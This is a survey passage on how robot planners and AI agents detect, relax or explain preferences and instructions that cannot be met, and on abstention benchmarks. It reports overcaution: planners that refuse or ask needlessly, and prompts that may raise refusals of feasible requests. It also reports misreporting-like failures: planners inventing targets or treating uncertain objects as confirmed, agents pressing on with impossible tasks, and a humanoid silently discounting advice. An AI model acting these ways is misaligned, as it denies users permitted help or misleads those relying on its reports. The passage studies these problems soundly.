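Even with perfect constraints, a failed search doesn't prove that a preference is impossible to satisfy. Silver and colleagues' solver starts from an initial guess and repeatedly changes a few of the variables at random. It returns the first set of values that satisfies all the constraints, or stops at a time limit. They set long limits and report that the solver always succeeded in their experiments. They presumably mean the main experiments, since the robot can only demonstrate its fallback of planning without the preference when the first attempt fails.

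The risk of missing a solution depends on how rare solutions are. If each guess were independent and had a chance $p$ of being a solution, the chance of missing every time in $N$ guesses would be

$$(1-p)^N$$

If each guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a solution, the solver would find none 37% of the time after 10,000 guesses and 0.7% of the time after 50,000. But $p$ is unknown, so the robot can't determine how many guesses are enough. Adding preferences usually makes solutions rarer, so the solver is more likely to miss one on the first attempt, with the preference, than on the second, without it. The robot may then treat a preference as impossible to satisfy when it was only hard to satisfy.

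Programs that plan a robot's movements have the same problem. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2025), in *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility*, explain that the usual sampling methods eventually find a path if there is one but can run forever if there isn't, so a timeout doesn't show whether a path exists. Their method tries to prove that no path exists. It divides the possible combinations of joint angles into a grid of cells and at first assumes that all of them are free of obstacles. It then samples combinations, marks the cells of those that would cause a collision, and checks whether the marked cells separate the start from the goal. If they do, there is no path at that grid resolution.

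The method only needs to map enough obstacles to form a barrier. It also saves time by using the arm's structure. If the second link hits a wall, moving the joints beyond it won't help, so the program can mark all those combinations at once. Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the method on robots with up to seven joints, as many as Silver and colleagues' feeding arm has.

*Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* (Rath, Jindal and Thomas, 2026) presents a more useful kind of proof, which identifies the obstacles blocking the motion. A robot could then tell the user that the drink is in the way. The program traces the boundaries that obstacles create in the space of joint angles. It took seconds for robots with four joints and under four minutes for robots with five. Coarser tracing is faster but can overlook a narrow gap.

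Each of these proofs covers a single movement between two fixed positions. To show that no plan satisfies a preference, the robot would also have to rule out every other place for the plate and every other way to hold the fork. In *PDDLStream*, Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2018) prove that planning is undecidable in their planning language, which inspired the constraint generators in Silver and colleagues' system. This means that no program can correctly determine, for every problem, whether a plan exists. Their algorithms find a plan whenever there is one, but may search forever when there isn't.

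Many everyday conflicts are much simpler to prove. For the eight boxes, the robot only has to add up their widths, and the cooking robot can compare the rice in the cupboard with the least the user would accept. A robot could try such calculations first and use a long search only when they are inconclusive.

Some solvers can also prove that a set of logical and numerical constraints has no solution. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) uses one to plan factory processes. When no plan exists, the solver returns a minimal set of conflicting constraints, which a language model explains to the user. In three of four impossible cases, the system also proposed a specific repair. The proof is only as reliable as the factory model, but the user at least knows that searching longer won't help.

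### Scoring plans by their chance of success

Instead of a pass or fail, *Text2Interaction* gives each plan the joint probability introduced earlier, that it is feasible and meets the user's preference. Thumm and colleagues divide the preference into three kinds. Task preferences concern which skills the robot uses and in what order. Motion preferences concern the path and the grip, and control preferences concern qualities such as speed and softness. The probability that a plan satisfies the user is

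$$P(\text{feasible}) \times P(\text{task} \mid \text{feasible}) \times P(\text{control} \mid \text{feasible, task}) \times P(\text{motion} \mid \text{feasible, task, control})$$

A language model fixes the skills and the control settings before the planner starts, so the planner treats their two probabilities as constants. It then looks for the motions that maximise

$$\prod_t Q_t F_t$$

where $Q_t$ is the estimated chance that skill $t$ works and $F_t$, which comes from a short program that the language model writes for each skill, is the estimated chance that the user approves of the motion.

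Suppose a user wants a screwdriver handed over with the handle towards them. The robot has to pick it up and then pass it on. Thumm and colleagues describe three possible plans, and the numbers here are invented to illustrate them:

| Where the robot grips | $Q$ for picking up and passing | $F$ for picking up and passing | Chance both skills work | Sum of all four scores | Product of all four scores |
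|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.04 |
| Very tip | 0.1, 0.95 | 1, 1 | 0.10 | 3.05 | 0.10 |
| Rod | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.64 | 3.00 | 0.31 |

A robot that optimises only for success grips the handle, which leaves the user to take the other end. A robot that adds the scores tries to grip the tip and will probably drop the screwdriver. Multiplying the scores favours gripping the rod. If the task and control probabilities are both 0.9, the full formula gives this plan a 25% chance of satisfying the user.

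In a study with 18 people, 16 of whom had worked with robots before, 94% preferred this method to one that considered only success, and 83% agreed that it took their preferences into account. Thumm and colleagues also ran 45 simulated trials, three for each of 15 tasks that involved rearranging objects. The method succeeded about as often as the alternatives or more often, and scored significantly higher on preferences. It performed worst on vague requests, such as placing an object "as far left" on the table as possible.

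The study doesn't show what happens when a preference can't be satisfied, because the robot could hand over the screwdriver as people wanted. If the best product is zero, the planner treats the language model's sequence of skills as wrong. It gets several candidates for the next skill from the model, picks the best and tries to plan the rest again. The preference stays in the calculation, and Thumm and colleagues don't describe any step for telling the user that it can't be satisfied. They also warn that for unfamiliar requests, the language model tends to invent a preference program instead of leaving it empty. The robot could then give a high score to a plan that has little to do with what the user said.

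A graded score shows near misses better than a yes-or-no test does. One of the programs in *Text2Interaction* scores how well an object's position satisfies a request to place it to the left of a blue box. The score rises steadily from 0 at no distance to 1 at 10 cm. If there is only room to place the object 4 cm to the left, that placement scores 0.4. A yes-or-no test that required 10 cm would treat the preference as impossible, and one that accepted any distance would pass it without showing that the fit is tight.

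But an overall score of 0.4 could also describe a plan that places the object a full 10 cm away and has a 40% chance of working. In that case, the preference fits the table, and the robot needs a better grip or another try. In the first case, practice would not help. A robot can avoid this confusion by keeping the two numbers separate. *LIBERO-PeRM* similarly evaluates robots on task success and preference satisfaction separately, grading preference satisfaction as 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1.

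A yes-or-no test has the opposite weakness when a preference fits but makes the plan much worse. Silver and colleagues' solver returns the first solution it finds, so the robot doesn't learn how much better it could have done without the preference. They note that some wishes, such as having the robot move as fast as is safe, are more naturally expressed as costs than as constraints, and suggest a version that maximises the probability of satisfying the preferences. They add that it remains unclear how to combine several different costs.

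Planning twice would also work with graded scores. In the screwdriver example, the best plan that follows the preference has a 64% chance of working, compared with 90% for the best plan without it. The robot could tell the user that passing the handle first makes a drop more likely, and ask whether they would rather take the screwdriver by the other end.

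## Choosing which preference to give up when not all can be met

When the cooking robot can't satisfy all the preferences it has learned, it drops every one of them. Most people would rather give up one wish and keep the others. In planning research, "relaxation" means weakening or dropping part of a request so that some plan can meet the rest. To relax a request well, a robot has to know which part matters least to the person, and it should tell the person what it gave up.

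### Setting a price for each concession

The user can assign a penalty to each possible concession in advance. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (Kamale, Yu and Vasile, 2025) applies this approach to tasks written in temporal logic. Temporal logic is a formal language for stating what must happen over time, such as "eventually visit the bakery" or "stay out of the kitchen until the floor is dry". A planner can turn these statements into an automaton, a machine whose states record how much of the task is done.

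In their example, a robot has to pick up bread and ice cream from a supermarket. The user would accept bread from a local bakery for a penalty of 5, ice cream from another shop for a penalty of 7, or no ice cream for a penalty of 12. These are the options when the supermarket runs out:

| Missing from the supermarket | What the robot does instead | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | Goes to the bakery | 5 |
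| Ice cream | Goes to the other shop | 7 |
| Ice cream | Leaves it off the list | 12 |
| Both | Goes to the bakery and the other shop | 12 |
| Both | Goes to the bakery and leaves off the ice cream | 17 |

Based on penalties alone, the robot should always buy the missing items elsewhere. The user has not specified a penalty for going without bread, so bread is in effect a hard constraint, although where it comes from is a soft one. If the bakery has none either, the planner reports that the task is infeasible.

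The planner also counts travel. It minimises

$$\text{length of the route} + \lambda \times \text{total penalty}$$

where $\lambda$ converts penalty points into distance. With $\lambda = 1$, as in the paper's tests, the other shop costs 7 plus the length of the detour, and leaving off the ice cream costs 12. The detour is worthwhile only if it is shorter than 5 units.

Kamale and colleagues want the robot to relax a request only when necessary, so they attach no penalty to carrying it out as stated. But under this formula the robot may still relax a request it could have met. Suppose the supermarket has everything but is 20 units away, while the bakery and the other shop are next door. Shopping locally adds a penalty of 12 but almost no travel, so the planner skips the supermarket. The robot could avoid this by first planning without any relaxations and using the penalties only if that fails.

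### Finding the cheapest plan

The automaton for the shopping trip has four states: nothing bought, bread only, ice cream only, and both. The planner adds the user's concessions as extra transitions, so that reaching the bakery moves the robot from "nothing bought" to "bread only" with a penalty of 5. It then searches over pairs of a location and an automaton state, creating each pair only when the search reaches it, because building every pair in advance would take too much memory in a large city.

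The search method is A\*, which always extends the partial plan with the lowest value of

$$f = g + h$$

Here $g$ is the travel and penalties so far, and $h$ estimates the travel and penalties still to come. Kamale and colleagues base $h$ on how far the automaton is from a finished state, multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ that they choose by trial and error. If $h$ never exceeds the true remaining total, A\* finds the plan with the lowest total. A larger $\gamma$ makes the search favour plans that are nearly finished, so it runs faster but may miss the best plan.

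In one test, a robot on a 20 × 20 grid had to visit several labelled places, but two of them, b and e, didn't exist. It could replace b with k for a penalty of 3 points or with j for 5, and skip e for 2. On one map, the method found the plan with the lowest total penalty in 92.6% less time than a search with $h = 0$. On another, it was about as fast but replaced b with j, and the plan's total penalty was 16 points above the lowest possible. Choosing j over k can account for only 2 of those points, so the rest presumably came from extra travel.

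The researchers also tested both searches on a New York road network with 378,040 nodes. On the slowest task with relaxations, the exact search took 49 minutes and the faster search took under 9, but the faster search's plan had a 21% higher cost. On an easier task, the faster search cut the time from 234 to 68 seconds and raised the cost by less than 0.1%. The faster search can make a drive slightly longer, which may not bother anyone, but it can also give up something the user values more.

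The penalties in New York were only 3 and 5 points, while the routes cost tens of thousands, so the penalties had almost no influence on the plan. Allowing relaxations lowered the best possible cost of one task from 28,996 to 22,746. That drop would be consistent with the planner swapping in more convenient stops, although the paper doesn't specify whether the stops were in the same places both times. Penalties only express a preference if they are scaled sensibly relative to distance.

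### Working out what matters from a conversation

Few people would write down a penalty for every wish. Kurmaz (2026), in *AWARE-US*, has language models infer the importance of each wish from what the user says. The models are tool-calling agents that search a database of cars, rather than robots, but they face the same problem when no car meets the whole request. They work in four steps:

1. Ask the user about wishes that the original request left out, such as a maximum price or a minimum fuel economy.
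2. Search for cars that satisfy everything.
3. If there are none, drop the least important wish and search again.
4. Rank the remaining cars by how well they satisfy the user's preferences.

Kurmaz compared three ways of estimating importance. In "local weighting", the agent asks about one wish at a time and rates its importance from the answer. In "global weighting", it rates all the wishes together after the conversation. In "pairwise ranking", it compares every two wishes and counts how often each one wins. Two baselines ignore importance. The greedy baseline drops the wish whose removal leaves the fewest matching cars, as long as at least one remains. The other uses a solver-style check to find conflicting wishes and makes a small repair.

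The benchmark has 122 impossible requests. Each comes with a short description of a fictional buyer, written to reflect hidden importance weights, and the correct choice is to drop the wish with the lowest weight. The table shows the percentage of requests for which Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, chose correctly. The paper mixes up its labels for the last two settings, so the columns here follow the number of wishes the agents collected.

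| Method | Four wishes, only one of which can be dropped to get a match | Four wishes, any of which can be dropped | Two wishes, either of which can be dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local weighting | 46.3 | 55.0 | 63.4 |
| Global weighting | 65.9 | 40.0 | 65.9 |
| Pairwise ranking | 48.8 | 12.5 | 48.8 |
| Greedy | 43.9 | 12.5 | 48.8 |
| Solver-style | 14.6 | 10.0 | 22.0 |

The middle column is the best test of judgement. In the first setting, an agent that knew all four wishes could find the right one to drop by trying each in turn, without knowing the buyer's priorities. With only two wishes, guessing would be right about half the time. In the middle setting, guessing would be right about a quarter of the time, and only local and global weighting did better.

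Local weighting was also better at choosing the car. In the middle setting, it recommended the right one 47.5% of the time, compared with 25.0% for global weighting. Kurmaz suggests that a single pass over the whole conversation blurs the finer trade-offs needed for the final ranking.

Many errors came earlier, when the agent failed to learn what the buyer wanted. No car met any buyer's full request, but with pairwise ranking, Qwen3-8B found a match without dropping a preference in 30% to 37% of cases, so it must have missed or misunderstood at least one. A robot's check for fit could likewise pass only because its list of preferences is incomplete.

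Training Qwen3-8B on most of the benchmark raised its rate of correct choices from 44% to 52% with local weighting, and from 40% to 56% with global weighting. The test set was a fifth of the benchmark, or about 25 requests, so these gains amount to two and four more correct choices. Kurmaz tested only small models, and stronger ones would probably miss fewer wishes. Kurmaz also notes that the method assumes fixed preferences, although people may change their priorities during a conversation.

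### Making as few changes as possible

A database can test a request almost instantly, but a robot may need to solve a new planning problem for each combination of preferences it considers dropping. Ten preferences give 1,023 combinations. The robot can narrow the choice by looking for the smallest set of changes that would work.

*The Minimum Constraint Removal Problem with Three Robotics Applications* (Hauser, 2013) formulates this problem for robot motion as finding the fewest geometric constraints, such as obstacles, that must be removed to open a path from the start to the goal. Hauser proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

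Choosing is hard partly because each constraint counts only once, however often the path violates it. Suppose a robot has to cross a flat and should avoid the bedroom and the study if possible. It must go through one of them in the first half of the trip and through the bedroom in the second half. Either room violates one constraint in the first half, but going through the study first brings the total to two, while using the bedroom both times keeps it at one. A search that keeps only one path to each point, chosen for having the fewest violations so far, can therefore discard the best overall plan.

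*Graph-Based Heuristics for Minimum Constraint Removal in Cluttered Robot Motion Planning* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2026) presents a faster method that searches from both ends and then refines the sets of obstacles it finds. In six benchmarks, it was 3.4 to 33.7 times as fast as an exact search. It found the smallest set in three of them, and its sets in the other three were at most 31.25% larger than necessary. In a cluttered reaching task, it chose two objects to move, while a greedy search chose seven.

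Their method counts every removal equally. This is a reasonable first estimate of how much work a robot has to do, but a poor guide to what people care about. In the shopping example, buying ice cream elsewhere and going without it each count as one change, though the user considers one much worse. A user might also give up two trivial wishes to keep one important one.

### Explaining what is in the way

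A robot should be able to show a person the conflict before asking them to give up a preference. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that translates conversational English into temporal logic and explains in English why a task is unachievable. The longer account, *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues), includes a hospital robot that must carry meals to every patient's room without entering any public rooms. It can't do both, because some deliveries require crossing the central hall, which counts as a public room.

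To find a conflict, the system can remove the robot's restrictions one at a time. If the task becomes possible without a restriction, the system puts that restriction back, because it is part of the conflict. Otherwise it leaves the restriction out and tries the next one. The restrictions that remain form a minimal conflict, meaning that removing any one of them would make the task possible. The system records how it translated each sentence, so it can show users the relevant parts of their instructions.

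The result can include instructions that seem harmless. In another hospital example, the robot starts in the central hall and must always keep its camera on, but must not use it in restricted areas, which include the halls. The explanation also lists the instruction to avoid the lounge, because without it the robot could go straight into the lounge, where cameras are allowed.

The user could resolve this conflict by changing any of the four instructions, but the system doesn't rank them. A robot could combine this approach with Kurmaz's by finding the conflict first and then relaxing the least important instruction in it. That way, it wouldn't drop an unimportant instruction that has nothing to do with the conflict. It would still have to check for conflicts again afterwards, because a request can contain several. With the hospital meals, for example, the system explains only why the robot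 can't reach the first patient's room.

Lignos and colleagues tested how well the system understood commands from inexperienced users, but they only illustrated the explanations with worked examples, so their study doesn't show whether the explanations help people choose what to change.

A robot can also explain how the environment would have to change. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, define an excuse as a small change to the starting situation that would make a plan possible. Dropping the goal doesn't normally count. A robot that can't tidy the kitchen table might say that it could if the kitchen door were unlocked. For the eight boxes, the excuse would be that they would all fit in a row if the shelf were 20 cm wider, which also corrects the owner's mistake about the shelf.

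Suppose a robot needs to get through a locked door, and the key is in another locked room. It could give the locked door as its excuse, but the locked room is a better one, because if someone opened that room, the robot could fetch the key and unlock the door itself. Göbelbecker and colleagues rule out excuses with unnecessary changes, look for deeper causes like this one, and then prefer the excuse with the lowest total penalty for its changes. In one logistics problem, a fast search took about a second to find an excuse with a penalty of 5.5, while a search for the lowest penalty took 29 minutes and found one with a penalty of 4.5.

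Sometimes the robot can change its environment to make a task feasible. *Making Infeasible Tasks Feasible* (Kalluraya and Kantaros, 2026) describes a planner that has a robot build steps out of blocks to get to places it couldn't otherwise reach. In one example, the robot can climb only 1 unit at a time but has to get from a surface at height 1 to another at height 3. It carries a block of height 1 onto the lower surface and climbs up in two steps. In a home, the owner may have preferences about the furniture too, so the robot should ask before using a stool this way.

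When a person's goal is unsafe, the robot can propose another one. The robot in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (2024) learns beforehand which goals it can reach safely. If it can't reach the person's goal safely, it looks for a similar one that it can, such as picking up a different object, and acts only if the person accepts.

Staying close to the original request can be the wrong aim if the requested result is itself harmful. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) uses a language model to derive a safe goal from an unsafe instruction. Its prompt forbids the model from removing the unsafe wording while keeping the same harmful result. The model must also confirm that the robot has a valid way to achieve each outcome kept in the goal. If no safe goal is possible, the model must explain why.

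### When a robot drops advice without telling anyone

A robot that learns by maximising a reward may ignore a preference without anyone noticing. Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022), in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*, demonstrate this with a simulated humanoid that earns rewards for walking. A person advises it to prefer a straight, standing posture. The humanoid adds this advice to its reward but also learns how much weight to give the advice in each situation. It ends up walking almost as well as possible, so the person could easily believe the advice helped.

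The researchers compare two "preference trees" to see what happened. For the first, they show the person pairs of images of the humanoid and ask which posture is better. They pair the winning images in further rounds until one is left, as in a knockout tournament. A program then condenses the results into a tree with the preferred postures towards the top. For the second, the program repeats the tournament from the same starting pairs, but uses the humanoid's learned reward to pick the winners. When the advice matched the reward for walking, the two trees were the same. When the person favoured straight postures, the second tree ranked bent ones higher.

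In a user study, all 20 participants recognised that the two trees expressed different preferences, and 85% agreed that the second favoured bent postures. The second question was fairly easy, because the researchers told participants that the first tree favoured straight postures, then asked whether the other favoured bent ones.

The trees show that the humanoid rejected the advice, but not whether it had to. If the person only meant that it should keep its back straight, the humanoid might have been able to walk that way with slightly worse performance. Verma and colleagues didn't test this. A robot would need to look for the best upright walk to find out whether the preference was incompatible with the task or just inconvenient.

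Planners that use penalties can also drop a preference without the user noticing. Kamale and colleagues' program returns a route through the city, and a user who saw only the route might not realise that the robot had given up on the ice cream. The search records every concession, so the robot could easily list them before setting off.

### When the penalties are wrong

Penalties are stated preferences too, so they can be based on the same mistaken beliefs as the original request. A shopper may set a penalty of 7 for using the other shop without knowing that it sells only one flavour. Adding penalties together may also be wrong, because someone who doesn't mind one extra stop might hate making two. The true penalty for going to both the bakery and the other shop would then be more than 12.

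The robot could instead explain the situation and ask the user what to do, as it could with the owner of the shelf. The user then chooses between real options, such as a shop ten minutes away or no ice cream, rather than putting numbers on hypothetical ones. Kurmaz describes earlier systems that keep asking users to approve changes until a request becomes possible. *AWARE-US* is designed to avoid much of this back-and-forth, which can be tiring for users.

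How much a question is worth depends on how close the decision is. Suppose the robot is sure about the penalty of 7 for the other shop, but thinks the true penalty for going without ice cream could be anywhere from 8 to 16, with every value equally likely. If the detour is 2 units, the other shop costs 9 in total, and going there is a mistake only if the true penalty is below 9. The average loss from going without asking is

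$$\int_8^9 \frac{9-x}{8}\,dx = 0.0625$$

so it is hardly worth bothering the user. With a detour of 5 units, the other shop costs 12, and the same calculation gives an average loss of 1. A question is then worth 16 times as much. The robot can therefore act on rough penalties when one option is clearly better and save its questions for close decisions. This only works if the range is realistic. A robot that is too confident about a wrong penalty won't think it needs to ask.

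## Whether vision-language planners notice instructions that cannot be carried out

Most of the planners in the last two sections search through explicit constraints, so an impossible request usually shows up as a failed search. Many newer robots instead pass a camera image and an instruction to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and writes the plan as text. A VLM can write a plan even for an impossible request. The robot stops only if the model's output shows abstention, which means withholding execution by refusing, reporting the problem or asking a question.

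In May 2026, Yeke and colleagues measured how often vision-language models abstain when they should. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, pairs 1,250 photographs with 6,069 instructions, and the model should abstain on every one of the instructions.

### Eight reasons to hold back

The instructions fall into eight categories. The last column pools the results of the six main models tested.

| Category | Example | Instructions | Abstention rate |
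|---|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | "Give me the rubber duck" (there is no duck) | 1,250 | 41.3% |
| Ambiguous referent | "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table" (there are several) | 420 | 2.6% |
| Underspecified intent | "Move that over there" (nobody is pointing) | 1,246 | 12.0% |
| Subjective intent | "Hand me my favorite drink" (the robot doesn't know which it is) | 242 | 25.0% |
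| Physical infeasibility | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 | 9.3% |
| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?" (the robot can't smell) | 1,067 | 17.9% |
| Contradictory | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 837 | 23.7% |
| False premise | "Turn off the monitor" (it is already off) | 957 | 11.6% |

The term "false premise" usually covers any false assumption about the scene that an instruction relies on, which would include the missing duck. Yeke and colleagues use it only for requests whose result is already in place.

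The robot could carry out the ambiguous, underspecified and subjective requests once it knew what the person meant, so they aren't failures of fit. The contradictory instructions are closest to a preference that defeats its own task, because the person wants the robot to fetch the block but wants it done "without touching it".

The researchers took 250 photographs from each of five datasets and built the instructions in three phases:

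1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, describes each photograph in a fixed format. It lists the visible objects with their colours, sizes, states and locations, and adds some everyday objects that are absent.
2. A program with fixed rules searches the description for problems. For example, a window listed as open makes "open the window" a false premise.
3. Another program inserts the objects into one of 171 sentence templates. The benchmark keeps at most one instruction per category for each photograph.

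Only the first phase relies on a model, so anyone can trace why an instruction counts as impossible. But if the model misses an object in that phase, the later phases may label a feasible instruction as impossible.

Physical infeasibility, the category that matters most for the eight boxes, is also the smallest, with 50 instructions, or 0.8% of the benchmark. To find them, the program gives every object and location one of five sizes and looks for an object larger than the container. It compares one object with one place, so it cannot generate the eight-box problem, in which each box fits on the shelf but the row of boxes doesn't. Impossible requests are scarce elsewhere too. Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026) set out to include them in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, and 13 of their 258 instructions are infeasible.

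### How often the planners abstained

These are the May 2026 results for the whole benchmark and for the two categories closest to an incompatible preference:

| Model | All instructions | Physical infeasibility | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 26.0% | 36.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 8.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview | 16.5% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
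| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 2.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 10.0% | 5.4% |

Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot tasks, did worse than Google's older general-purpose model. The figures for physical infeasibility are rough. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 13 of 50 instructions, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%, and the other five models are too close to rank. Still, all six models wrote a plan for most of the impossible placements.

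The 2.6% for ambiguous objects is probably not as bad as it looks, because one of the templates produces requests such as "pick up the red bowl" for a scene with two red bowls, and many people would be happy with either. When Derner built the test set for CATWAY, he left out choices between interchangeable tableware because a sensible assistant would just pick one.

Model size made little difference within the GPT-5.4 family. The full model abstained on 12.9% of instructions, Mini on 14.2% and Nano on 12.5%. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 Mini abstain less overall. Its rate was 14.2% with no reasoning, 14.8% at the low setting, 11.6% at medium and 9.8% at high. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra deliberation helps the model construct workarounds. The decline came mainly from instructions with missing objects (from 12.7% with no reasoning to 4.6% at the high setting) and underspecified requests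 (from 17.7% to 5.1%). For physically infeasible instructions, such as putting a keyboard in a cup, abstentions rose from none out of 50 to four. That is too few to establish a trend, but it gives no reason to think that reasoning makes the model worse at noticing physical infeasibility.

### What the planners did instead

Yeke and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini summarise each of GPT-5.4's failures and group similar ones. In the largest group, with 964 cases, the planner picked one of several possible targets without asking. In another 702 cases, it treated an uncertain object as visually confirmed, and in 430 it made up a target, such as a red card beside a box.

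In 110 cases, the planner treated a subjective preference as a visible property. When told to fetch the ugliest mug, it chose one from the photograph without accounting for the user's taste. This error is easy to miss because the plan runs successfully and the robot brings a real mug.

When instructions were contradictory, the planner ignored the conflict and wrote an ordinary plan in 180 cases. In 81 cases it invented a compromise, such as placing an object on the "table area of the tray" when the instruction called for both the table and the tray. In 137 it found an indirect method, such as pushing a cup with a cloth to avoid touching it.

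I don't think using a cloth should count as a failure. Someone who says not to touch a cup may be worried about germs or fingerprints, and a cloth would deal with either. The benchmark classes such an instruction as impossible to satisfy, which is true only on a strict reading of "touch". Similarly, 287 of the failures were plans to search for a missing object and then pick it up, and looking around first is often sensible.

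### Telling the planner that it may refuse

The original prompt asked each model what it would do to complete the task and didn't mention refusing. Yeke and colleagues tried three other prompts on 1,000 of the instructions. The first listed situations in which the robot should abstain, the second gave one worked example from each category plus one ordinary task, and the third did both.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
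|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| List of situations | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

Such large gains from a few paragraphs of text suggest that the models could already recognise most of the problems, but produced plans anyway because the original prompt asked for them.

But the new prompts nearly give away the answers. The list covers all eight categories almost one by one, and one worked example, a chair that won't fit inside a mug, is nearly the same problem as the keyboard and the cup. The results don't show how a planner would handle a problem that isn't on the list. With both additions, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 abstained on every physically infeasible instruction, but if the 1,000 instructions were a proportional sample, only about eight were physically infeasible.

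### The cost of refusing too much

A planner that refused everything would score 100% on RoboAbstention. The benchmark has no instructions that the robot should carry out, so it can't detect over-abstention, which is refusing a request that the robot could have met. The new prompts may have helped the models recognise impossible requests, or only made them refuse more often.

The condition worked out earlier for household tests gives an idea of how much over-abstention would cancel the gain. Suppose 5% of requests are impossible and the robot succeeds at 80% of the possible ones it attempts. Raising the abstention rate on impossible requests from 18.2% to 93.6% then improves the overall score only if

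$$0.05 \times (0.936 - 0.182) > 0.95 \times 0.8 \times f$$

where $f$ is the extra share of possible requests that the new prompt makes the robot decline. The limit is about 5%. A prompt that made the robot turn down one more possible request in ten would do more harm than good.

The scoring also ignores the reason for abstaining. A language model judges each response as "act" or "abstain" and counts questions, refusals and plans to check something first as abstention. It agreed with human labels on 97.5% of a sample of 200 responses. But a planner that declined to put the keyboard in the cup because it couldn't see a keyboard would get full credit. By contrast, *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark for smart-home assistants that mixes feasible and infeasible requests, counts a refusal only if the assistant correctly explains what makes the request infeasible,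 such as a device that doesn't exist, a change beyond the device's limits, or conflicting times.

Derner's November 2026 experiments show how a robot can be too cautious to be useful. He tested three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, on written descriptions of scenes, each with and without a short reasoning step. The instructions were clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. With his default losses, a robot that refused all 441 household test instructions would lose 2.25 points per instruction, and one that always asked a question would lose 1.02. CATWAY lost 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simply prompting the model or letting it write a plan.

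One of the simpler methods Derner tried has the model classify each instruction ten times and treats the answers as votes. If $n_c$ votes go to condition $c$, its estimated probability is

$$p_c = \frac{n_c + \nu}{10 + 4\nu}$$

where $\nu$ keeps some probability for conditions that got no votes. Suppose $\nu$ is 0.5 and all ten votes are for "clear". The probability of "clear" is then 87.5%, which leaves about 4.2% for each of the other three conditions. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20 points, so even that small probability matters. The expected loss is 1.17 for executing and 1.0 for asking, and the robot asks about an instruction that the model has called clear ten times out of ten.

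With these losses, the robot executes after a unanimous vote only if $\nu$ is below 5/12. In two of the six model set-ups, the voting method carried out no clear instructions. CATWAY avoids this by combining the votes with the model's ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible or risky the instruction is. It still executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions.

Training can also increase correct refusals without causing many false ones, at least in image editing. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a model that refused 93.0% of 1,050 infeasible requests and wrongly refused 0.8% of 1,050 feasible ones. When the researchers replaced the explanations in its training examples with generic refusals, the model refused only 80.1% of the infeasible requests and wrongly refused 1.5% of the feasible ones. The explanations seem to have helped it both refuse infeasible requests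 and accept feasible ones. Editing images is very different from moving furniture, but robot researchers could train planners on explained refusals in the same way.

### Agents with missing tools

Software agents face a similar problem when they lack a tool that a task requires. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, took solvable tasks from four public benchmarks and had three strong models complete them. They then removed the tools that all the successful runs had used. For example, an agent might have to make a payment without the payment tool. This produced 1,036 tasks meant to be impossible. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible with the remaining tools.

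Each agent had instructions to assess whether the task was feasible before starting, and to stop if a necessary tool was missing. In these May 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 still continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 54.6% and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. A failed attempt used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as stopping early.

Here, reasoning reduced wrong continuations in mid-sized models, the opposite of its effect in RoboAbstention. The rate fell from 75.7% to 61.1% for one Qwen model and from 72.4% to 57.8% for another. For the largest Qwen model it rose slightly, from 40.0% to 44.7%, and the researchers noticed that reasoning led the model to make helpful-sounding suggestions when it should have stopped. Model size didn't have a consistent effect either. Larger Qwen models stopped more reliably, but the largest Llama model did much worse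 than a smaller one.

Splitting the work between two models helped far more. One model planned the task and listed what it needed, and another carried out the plan. Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued on 57.8% of impossible tasks when it worked alone and 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. Swapping the executor made little difference, so most of the improvement seems to come from listing the required tools before using any. A robot could similarly list the space, objects and abilities a preference requires before planning any movements.

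This result doesn't account for over-abstention either, because Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs only on impossible tasks. Their joint score counts stopping on a solvable task as a failure, but for the pairs they calculate it using the executor's success rate when it worked alone, which in effect assumes that the planner never stops a solvable task.

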